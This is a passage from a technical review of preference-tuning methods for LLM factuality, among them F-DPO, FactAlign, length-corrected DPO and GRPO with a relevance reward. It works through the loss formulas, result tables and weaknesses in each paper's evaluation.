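The $\sigma$ factor is the pair's weight in the gradient. The paper does not report $\beta$, so the weights below assume 0.1, the value FLAME used.

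| Gap $m$ | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 50, ordinary DPO has almost stopped training on the pair, while F-DPO still trains at nearly full strength. F-DPO's training signal weakens only when the gap approaches 100. For two answers of 300 tokens each, a gap of 100 requires changing the probability of the average token by about 18%. Very short answers would need much larger changes per token, so those pairs may keep their full weight until training ends.

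This also shifts the balance between the two signals during training. At the start, the 20,000 pairs with a margin have a weight of 1 and the other 25,000 have a weight of 0.5, so the margin pairs have about 62% of the total weight. If every gap grows to 20, the weight of the ordinary pairs drops to 0.12 and the margin pairs' share rises to 87%. The remaining preferences, such as those for style or completeness, count for less and less.

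A large margin also amplifies any bias in the labels. Suppose that 60% of the labels favor answer $a$ over answer $b$, and that the margin applies to all of them. The loss is then lowest where

$$0.6\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda - m]\big) = 0.4\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda + m]\big)$$

Ordinary DPO would settle at a gap of 4.1, but with $\lambda = 100$ the best gap is about 93. So if the labels favor an irrelevant trait in 60% of pairs, a model that trains for long enough could learn a strong preference for it.

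The team tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 and found large gains over ordinary DPO already at $\lambda = 20$. They warn that values above 100 bring diminishing returns and may suppress helpfulness, but 100 was the largest value they listed.

### Results on seven models

The team used GPT-4o-mini to rate answers from 0 to 10 for factuality. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. These are the rates on prompts held out from the Skywork data:

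| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a test set of 500 prompts. If so, ordinary DPO added only four hallucinated answers for Qwen2.5-14B, and F-DPO produced two fewer than the original Gemma-2-9B. The large improvements are much harder to attribute to chance. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rate over three training runs averaged 41.3% for ordinary DPO and 29.2% for F-DPO, with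 standard errors below one percentage point.

The team also tested the swap and the margin separately on five models:

| Hallucination rate | Neither | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

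(The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three reported measures, so one row may be a copying error.)

The margin helped more than the swap in four of the five models, even though the margin alone leaves false answers in the preferred position. This may be because the paper defines $\Delta$ as the rejected answer's label minus the preferred one's, with 1 for false. Without a swap, a pair that prefers the false answer has $\Delta = -1$, and its weight at the start of training is $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005. If the team applied the formula unchanged, the margin-only version practically discarded these pairs, while the swap turns them into useful examples.

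It is less clear whether training on preferences between two false answers helps. Removing those 10,000 pairs raised the hallucination rate in three of five models and lowered it in two, but it also raised the average factuality score in four.

### Did F-DPO make answers more helpful?

GPT-4o-mini also rated helpfulness from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the score before DPO, after ordinary DPO and after F-DPO.

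| Model | Held-out Skywork prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.90 / 8.13 / 8.43 | 8.50 / 8.50 / 8.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.76 / 5.92 / 7.07 | 8.21 / 8.21 / 8.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.21 / 7.33 / 8.01 | 8.54 / 8.40 / 8.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.57 / 6.36 / 7.50 | 8.40 / 8.35 / 8.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.51 / 5.02 / 6.01 | 7.30 / 7.11 / 7.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.30 / 7.34 / 7.45 | 8.10 / 8.14 / 8.12 |
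| Gemma-2-2B | 6.79 / 6.98 / 7.23 | 8.10 / 8.06 / 8.14 |

Compared with the original models, F-DPO raised helpfulness by an average of 1.09 points on the Skywork prompts, but by only 0.03 on AlpacaEval. Factuality scores rose by 0.83 and 0.01 points, respectively. Scores on AlpacaEval were already high, which left less room to improve. Still, most of the benefit appeared on prompts from the same source as the training data.

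Qwen3-8B did not gain factuality at the expense of helpfulness on either the Skywork prompts or AlpacaEval. On the Skywork prompts, both rose. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 and factuality from 8.48 to 8.33, while the hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a small trade-off, in which the model lost some helpfulness despite having the largest drop in hallucinations, but that drop occurred on the Skywork prompts and the loss of helpfulness on AlpacaEval.

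### What does the factuality label measure?

GPT-4o-mini was instructed to label a training answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, or left out critical facts. A short answer with no false statements could therefore get the same label as an invented one. The helpfulness judge was also instructed to consider whether the answer was complete, so the factuality label partly measures helpfulness. This may explain why F-DPO scored higher for helpfulness than ordinary DPO on the Skywork prompts for all seven models.

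Under the same instructions, invented names and fabricated details count as hallucinations, and F-DPO has no step that exempts fiction. The F-DPO paper recommends the method for factual and safety-critical tasks rather than creative writing.

The factuality scores used in testing have a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a guide to breaking into a government agency's encrypted communications. The ordinary DPO model goes along with the request and gets a factuality score of 1, partly because its answer promotes illegal acts. The F-DPO model declines to give instructions and gets a 9. Declining is safer, but it is little evidence that the model states facts correctly. If the test set contains many such prompts, part of the measured gain in factuality comes from refusals.

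GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, without looking anything up, which could have inflated the gains. The authors reply that its factuality scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers. That supports using GPT-4o-mini as a judge in general, but the paper doesn't report the sample size or whether the judge was equally accurate on answers from models trained on its labels.

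The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it has fixed correct answers. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On 500 questions, F-DPO's gain over the original model is about 42 more correct answers.

The paper reports no response lengths, although it describes F-DPO's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise. It also has no factuality-only run. Training only on the 20,000 pairs with one true and one false answer would have been close to such a run and shown what the remaining preference pairs contribute.

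*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also gives each whole answer a binary score, but a model checks the answer against up to ten retrieved web pages instead of relying on memory. The method uses these scores in reinforcement learning, typically for 2,000 steps. When the researchers used VeriScore's graded scores instead, they stopped after 1,000 steps to avoid damaging performance on general usefulness benchmarks. A coarse label can therefore do less harm to other abilities than a detailed one, at least in reinforcement learning.

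### FactAlign: scoring accuracy and detail together

Precision alone favors short answers, as the earlier comparison of a 5-claim answer with a 20-claim one showed. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) instead trains on the $F_1$ score, which also counts recall. With a target of 20 true claims, the short answer scores 0.4 and the long one 0.8. Padding the short answer with false claims lowers its score to 0.25.

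(The paper prints recall as the number of all claims, true or false, divided by the target. Its results fit the version that counts only true claims. The untrained Gemma model in the table below would score about 72 with the printed formula and 62 with the other, and the reported score is 61.7.)

#### Training without pairs

FactAlign uses a relative of DPO called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs no pairs. Each answer has its own label, desirable or undesirable. Leaving out optional weights, the loss for one answer is

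$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y) - z\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z - h(y)\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where $h(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO, and $z$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. Training pushes desirable answers above this moving reference point and undesirable ones below it. If $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer's log-ratio is 10 above $z$, the loss is 0.27 for a desirable answer and 0.73 for an undesirable one.

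For factual prompts, an answer is desirable if its $F_1$ score exceeds 0.75, with a target of 100 true claims. The label therefore depends heavily on how much detail the answer gives. An answer with 60 claims, all true, scores exactly 0.75 and counts as undesirable, while one with 100 true claims and 66 false ones scores slightly more and counts as desirable. The target suits the test prompts, which ask for as many details and examples as possible, but it doesn't suit a user who wants a quick answer.

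A second loss term partly counteracts this by applying KTO to each sentence. A sentence is labeled desirable only if the checker finds that all its claims are supported, so the term penalizes false sentences even in an answer with a high overall score. Mask-DPO also uses sentence labels, but still requires pairs of whole answers.

The helpfulness data comes from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. Huang and Chen split these pairs, treating the preferred answers as desirable and the rejected ones as undesirable. They trained for three rounds, and in each round the current model wrote new answers for the factuality data.

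#### Claim counts and helpfulness

Each cell below gives the values before and after training. LongFact is a set of requests for detailed information about specific subjects. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Gemma-2B | Phi3-Mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, $F_1$ | 61.7 → 86.5 | 66.9 → 82.3 | 80.0 → 87.3 |
| LongFact, precision | 77.4 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 |
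| LongFact, claims | 66.8 → 135.1 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 121.5 → 132.6 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 57.0 → 59.8 | 58.3 → 61.2 | 55.0 → 62.8 |
| Biographies, claims | 27.4 → 51.7 | 36.7 → 49.6 | 50.6 → 55.7 |
| MT-Bench | 4.41 → 5.70 | 6.58 → 6.63 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

After training, all three models wrote more claims and a larger share of them were true, but the number of false claims did not always fall. Multiplying the average claim count by precision gives a rough estimate of 52 true and 15 false claims per LongFact answer for Gemma-2B before training, and 108 true and 28 false after. For Llama-3-8B, true claims rose from about 87 to 104, while false ones fell from about 34 to 29.

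Helpfulness rose clearly only for Gemma-2B, which began with SFT alone. The other two models had already gone through preference training, and their gains of 0.05 and 0.06 points are too small to be meaningful. Huang and Chen do not report MT-Bench scores for models trained on only one of the two datasets, so we can't tell whether the factuality data raised or lowered those scores. They also do not report response lengths in words or tokens.

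#### When general preferences improve factuality

The run closest to factuality-only tuning did not use UltraFeedback. The LongFact results below are for Gemma-2B after one round of training.

| Training data | $F_1$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| Factuality data only | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| General preferences only | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| Both | 77.1 | 78.4 |

Huang and Chen found that training on either general or factuality data alone lowered precision, while training on both raised it slightly. They explain that without general data, their model overfitted and often repeated itself. The general data may therefore have helped by preventing this failure, rather than by teaching the model facts. In FLAME, by contrast, adding an instruction-following signal to factuality-only tuning lowered precision.

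Amatya and colleagues ran three rounds of training without general data and also got a worse model, but one that repeated itself less. Its average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, and the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. However, claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, false claims grew faster than true ones, and the $F_1$ score fell by 2.6 points. A score that rewards detail can therefore make answers denser without making them longer.

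Amatya and colleagues also tested Huang and Chen's released Llama-3-8B model. It made 6% more true claims and 19% fewer false ones than the original, with almost the same total number of claims. Its $F_1$ score was 2.7 points higher, a smaller gain than the 7.3 points Huang and Chen reported. When Amatya and colleagues used the method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct themselves, precision on biographies was 34.3%, compared with 35.1% before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

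#### Choosing a target

Huang and Chen could move their model towards precision or recall by changing the share of training answers labeled by each measure. This gives a developer some control over how detailed answers are, but the setting applies to all prompts at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead computes recall from a checklist, so it measures whether an answer covers particular points rather than how many claims it makes. For DPO, the paper samples eight answers per question and pairs the two with the highest and lowest combined precision-and-recall rewards.

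### Adding a fact check to a preference score

A developer can also keep an existing reward model and add the results of separate checks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, write the combined reward as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Each $a_i$ is the result of one check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects as necessary for prompt $x$. In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference score, whereas in F-DPO it is the margin.

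The factuality check compares two answers instead of verifying every claim. A language model finds an important point on which they disagree, writes a search query about it, gathers evidence and scores both answers. This needs far fewer searches than FActScore, but it cannot detect an error that both answers share. The instruction-following check extracts explicit requirements from the prompt, such as a word limit, and generates Python code to test whether the answer meets them.

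Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. Even with equal weights, a signal with a wider range of scores has more effect on the total. If two answers differ by 0.05 on the preference score and by 0.5 on the fact check, the fact check determines which one ranks higher. FLAME's composite score gave precision extra weight.

#### How much the checks contributed

To test the checks, the team replaced each one with a single overall score from the same language model. The table shows how often the combined reward chose the better of two answers. In each cell, the first figure is for a version using GPT-4o mini, and the second is for one built mainly on Llama-3-8B. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test correctness, while IFBench tests whether answers meet the prompt's requirements.

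| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1 / 66.4 | 68.2 / 52.9 | 75.5 / 66.9 |
| Fact check replaced | 54.0 / 51.9 | 52.9 / 51.6 | 73.6 / 65.8 |
| Requirement check replaced | 74.7 / 58.0 | 66.2 / 57.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 / 44.8 | 58.8 / 55.5 | 58.8 / 57.2 |

With GPT-4o mini, the fact check added 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench. With Llama-3-8B, it also helped on RM-Bench, but accuracy on JudgeBench stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. By default, the evidence came from the language model's own memory. Using Google instead slightly lowered the overall average in both versions. The paper suggests that irrelevant search results may be the cause.

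#### Training on the combined score

For DPO, the team used the weaker Llama-based version. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr SFT model generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the team paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring answer.

| Training pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
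| Ranked by ArmoRM alone | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Ranked by the combined reward | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

Training on human preferences alone made the model worse at answering factual questions from TriviaQA. Training with the combined reward eliminated this drop and further raised scores on IFEval and CELLO, which test instruction following. Scores on MT-Bench, the broadest test of helpfulness here, hardly changed.

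The advantage was less consistent when the team ranked existing UltraFeedback answers from other models. Compared with ArmoRM alone, the combined reward raised the TriviaQA score from 52.5 to 55.1, but lowered TruthfulQA from 45.0 to 44.1, CELLO from 60.8 to 60.1 and MT-Bench from 6.0 to 5.8. This again suggests that it matters whether a model learns from its own answers.

These experiments do not show which check produced the gains, because the team replaced the checks only when testing the reward, not in DPO training. The team also did not train on fact-check scores alone, so the comparison shows what fact and requirement checks add to a preference signal, but not what a preference signal adds to factuality-only tuning. They did not count claims in long answers or report response length.

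#### From DPO to reinforcement learning

*AgentV-RL* (2026) takes these ideas beyond DPO by applying verification agents to reasoning problems. One agent follows a solution from its premises to its conclusion, while another works backwards from the conclusion to the question. The system uses their verdicts to choose among several solutions or to revise one. It therefore builds on how the earlier work checks answers, but not on how it trains for factuality.

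*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, is closer to combined tuning, although it uses reinforcement learning. It adds a factuality penalty to the reward for doing the medical task well. The model could reduce a simple penalty on the share of false claims by adding true claims of little value, so the method groups similar claims and weights them by importance. It also makes the penalty depend on the task reward through a sigmoid function, so the full penalty applies only once the model reasons well enough.

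## Matching lengths and rewarding relevance

Deleting a false claim shortens an answer, so the preferred answers in factuality pairs tend to be shorter, and a model trained on them with DPO can learn to write less instead of more accurately. Pairing answers of similar length helps preserve detail, but in the best-documented experiment the model still became less helpful. Adding a reward for relevance fixed that in reinforcement learning, but it is still unknown whether it would in DPO.

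### How a small difference in length grows

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied the opposite case, in which people slightly prefer longer answers. The preferred answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. After DPO on these pairs, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. In one run on the conversations, answer length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

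The DPO loss helps explain why a small difference grows. Suppose the shorter answer is preferred in 65% of pairs and nothing else distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. By the same calculation as for contradictory labels, the best gap between the log-ratios is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.65}{0.35}$, or 6.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. The model raises the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one by a factor of about 490. The effect would be weaker in real pairs because they differ in other ways, but the formula predicts that a smaller $\beta$ makes it stronger. Park and colleagues found this pattern, with answers becoming longer as $\beta$ decreased.

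This bias is hard to detect in the training data. A DPO model implicitly scores each answer by its log-ratio times $\beta$. That score had little or no relation to length on the answers in the datasets, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the score on answers the trained model wrote.

Their remedy adds the difference in length to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,]\big)\Big]$$

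Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.62, so the model learns more from that pair. The correction kept answers much closer to their original length, with little change in win rate at the same $\beta$. For factuality pairs, where the shortcut is to write shorter answers, $\alpha$ would have to be negative, which the paper did not test.

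The correction can also go too far. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested it on MultiPref, a set of human preferences. The correction removed 77 to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the trained model then favored the shorter of two answers.

Another remedy is to add tied pairs, whose answers are equally good but differ in a feature such as length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a result by Moya and colleagues that training on ties makes a DPO model rely less on such features overall. It also proposes a way to choose the most useful ties.

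*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that length was an easy shortcut in preference pairs generated by Qwen and Gemma models, but not in pairs from Olmo 2 models. Some of the Olmo 2 pairs still produced poor results, so the researchers looked for differences in style, such as the use of bold text.

### A correction that made answers too long

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, report an extreme case of preference pairs that accidentally favored short answers. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic texts about 265 articles, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The preferred answers were reference answers, and the rejected ones came from the model. The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs and, on average, two to three and a half times as long as the preferred one.

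About two thirds of the rejected answers were also factually correct. In those pairs, DPO could learn only differences in style, and it made correct answers less likely.

The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the articles, without showing them the text:

| Training | Average answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 words | 56.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 15 words | 54.6% |
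| SamPO | 2 words | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO, halfway through | 200 words | 59.2% |
| Style-debiased DPO, at the end | 382 words | 58.0% |

SamPO is an earlier method of correcting for length. It randomly samples tokens from the longer answer so that the loss uses the same number of tokens from both. In this study, it reduced the model's answers to just the choice, such as "Answer: B."

Style-debiased DPO instead swaps the preferred and rejected answers in every pair where the model's own answer was correct. It then weights the swapped pairs so that their effect on style cancels that of the unswapped pairs. Suppose the model's answer is wrong in 100 of 300 pairs. Those 100 pairs train the model to prefer the short reference style. The other 200 are swapped and train it to prefer the opposite, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

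This balance holds only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. By the end of training, 14% of answers were longer than 1,000 words. Typically, the model gave its answer early, then kept going and repeated an explanatory sentence. One response repeated the same sentence 23 times. Answers that ran to the length limit were less accurate than the others.

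Swapping the pairs contributed to this failure. All the reference answers ended the same way, so making them less likely also taught the model not to stop. Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the end-of-answer token from the loss, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The accuracy figures cover only the final choice, so they don't show how many claims in the 200-word explanations were true. The experiment also mixed answers from two sources, which can differ in style. Sampling both answers from the same model avoids most of these differences, but the more accurate answer may still be shorter.

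### Pairing answers of similar length

Chen and colleagues dealt with this when they chose their preference pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about which facts it was sure of before answering. Llama 4 wrote roughly 7,000 factual questions for training, modeled on real user prompts and on questions from LongFact.

In the SFT stage, the model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the one with the highest factual precision. For DPO, it wrote ten answers to each of the other 4,000. For each question, the team kept the pair with the largest difference in precision if the difference was more than 0.1 and the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. This produced 3,700 pairs.

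VeriScore measured precision and the number of true claims on six sets of factual prompts, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model. These are the averages:

| Model | Factual precision | True claims | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| After SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| After SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |

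SFT on the most precise answers, regardless of their length, reduced the number of true claims the model made by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised that number above its original level and improved precision further. This suggests that matching lengths protects detail. Chen and colleagues say it helped, but they give no results for DPO on unmatched pairs.

Answers can become more detailed without becoming more helpful. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, DPO raised precision from the original model's 22.2 to 50.9 and the number of true claims from 7.8 to 16.4, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 30.1% of the time. On biographies, the win rate was 48.3%, so a test on biographies alone would have missed most of the loss in helpfulness. This may be because almost any true claim about the right person is relevant to a biography.

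As in FLAME, the judge did not check facts and may have favored longer answers. The paper does not report how long the DPO model's answers were.

In FLAME, factuality-only tuning made the model more helpful than its SFT starting point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively to be helpful, so it may have had more helpfulness to lose.

#### Matching the number of claims

Two answers of equal length can contain very different numbers of claims if one is full of general remarks. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches answers by number of claims instead of words. The model, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summarized hospital stays from patients' records. It wrote eight summaries per prompt, and the two summaries in a pair could differ by at most six claims.

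Each summary earned one point for every claim the records supported, and lost three points for every claim they contradicted and half a point for every claim they didn't address. The score also included a small bonus for covering more claims, up to 12, and penalties for repetition. The preferred summary had to score at least two points higher than the rejected one, and the rejected one had to contain at least one claim that the checker flagged with high confidence as contradicted.

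Even these confident flags were right only about 29% of the time. But the preferred summaries averaged 0.5 predicted contradictions and the rejected ones averaged 4.8, so the choice between them did not depend on any one flag.

DPO reduced the share of contradicted claims from 10.7% to 1.9%, according to the checker that selected the preference pairs. GPT-4o, which was not used to select those pairs, measured a smaller drop, from 11.6% to 6.4%. Two researchers in the field compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the DPO model more faithful to the records in 56 cases and the original model in 18. In a separate test on 1,000 other patients, contradictions fell while the number of claims hardly changed.

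The model had the records in its prompt, so this experiment tests whether it stays close to a source, not whether it recalls facts correctly. The comparison of 56 to 18 also measures faithfulness, not overall usefulness.

### Ranking pairs by coverage as well as precision

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compares DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore with DPO on pairs ranked by a combined score for coverage and accuracy. Both runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter SFT model, and neither limited the length difference between the responses in a pair. The table gives the results on LongFact. The target for full recall is 64 true claims, and the win rates are against the SFT model.

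| Training after SFT | Recall | Factual precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| DPO, FActScore | 40.7 | 76.5 | 47.2 |
| DPO, coverage and accuracy | 43.2 | 77.9 | 56.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, FActScore | 40.6 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, FActScore and number of claims | 65.2 | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 66.8 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

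DPO on FActScore pairs did not reduce detail, even without length matching, but it barely changed the model, raising precision by only half a point. Ranking by coverage and accuracy gave slightly higher precision and detail, and raised the win rate by almost ten points.

For that win rate, however, GPT-4.1 ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness rather than general helpfulness, so an answer with more claims had an advantage whether or not the user needed them. This may be why rewarding the number of claims raised the win rate so much here, while a similar reward lowered it in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the judge assessed how well the answer followed the instruction.

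### A reward with three terms

After DPO, Chen and colleagues turned to online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes four answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In early experiments, rewarding accuracy and detail could produce answers that were precise and full of true claims but hardly addressed the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

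The final reward therefore has a third term for relevance. For an answer $y$ with $T$ claims, $F$ of them true, it is

$$R(y) = \underbrace{\frac{F}{T+1}}_{\text{precision}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \log(1+F)}_{\text{detail}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,\big]}_{\text{relevance}}$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The precision term has an extra 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also penalizes very short answers. If all its claims are true, an answer scores 0.5 with one claim, 0.9 with nine and 0.98 with 49.

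The detail term grows with the number of true claims, but more and more slowly. Going from 9 to 19 true claims adds as much as going from 19 to 39.

The relevance term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer over $y_{\text{ref}}$, the original model's answer to the same question, and adds nothing otherwise. The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, so the relevance signal stays separate from the factuality signal.

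Computing the reward requires fact-checking every new answer, and the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. The team cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. For the final tests, they used the original VeriScore and a different judge, GPT-4o, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting one checker or judge.

### What the relevance term changed

The team trained models with different combinations of the three terms. These are again averages over the six test sets:

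| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Factual precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
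| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Comparing the precision reward with and without the relevance term is the cleanest test of adding a helpfulness signal to factuality training, because nothing else in the reward changed. With the term, the win rate was 10.9 points higher, but precision was 1.6 points lower, and the average answer had one fewer true claim and 0.7 more false ones. Given the number of prompts, the standard error of each average win rate is at most about 1.4 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gain. The drop in precision is small enough that it could be due to variation between training runs.

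In FLAME, longer answers may explain part of the higher win rate. Here the number of claims hardly changed, so the gain must have come mostly from something else, probably from more of the claims answering the question.

The precision reward alone did not reduce detail either. True claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because the extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers. But the win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the facts being less relevant.

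Adding the detail term without the relevance term made this worse. Precision and the number of true claims rose again, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model had added general statements to its answers that were true but had little to do with the question. An $F_1$ score based on these counts would not have revealed the problem either, because it treats every true claim as useful.

The weights explain why the problem returned in the last row. With $\lambda = \mu = 0.1$, losing the judge's vote lowers an answer's reward by 0.1. The model can make up for this by raising $1+F$ by a factor of 2.7, for example by stating 56 true claims instead of 20. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the same $\mu$, it would have to raise $1+F$ by a factor of about 22,000.

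### Other rewards that change how much a model says

The form of the factuality reward strongly affects how much detail answers contain. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information.

This strongly favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is completely right 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims is completely right 60% of the time. Halving the number of claims therefore raises the expected reward by 0.24, which is more than the largest possible penalty for leaving things out.

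After training, Qwen3-4B made 14.7 claims per LongFact answer, down from 22.6. Precision rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but each answer still had about six fewer true claims. In biographies, claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but precision rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, so true claims increased from about 4.8 to 6.1. The model also learned to decline about 30% of the biography requests. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop answers from getting shorter, but each involved trade-offs.

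Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics, which list points a good answer should cover. The answers became more complete but also wordier, with more unnecessary or false content. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the trained models' answers beat the original model's only 22.1% of the time.

To solve this, they added a precision reward that counts a part of an answer only if it is both correct and necessary. The win rate rose to 74.1%, with shorter answers and similar coverage of the rubric. On another medical test set, it rose from 10.6% to 68.0%. This reward includes relevance in the score for each part of the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues judge the answer as a whole.

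### Would a relevance signal work as well in DPO?

Chen's best model beat the original 54.4% of the time, 16.6 points more than the DPO model did. Online training with the precision reward alone accounts for 5.7 of those points, and the relevance term for the other 10.9. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a relevance signal would recover most of the helpfulness lost in DPO, and there are reasons to expect it would recover less.

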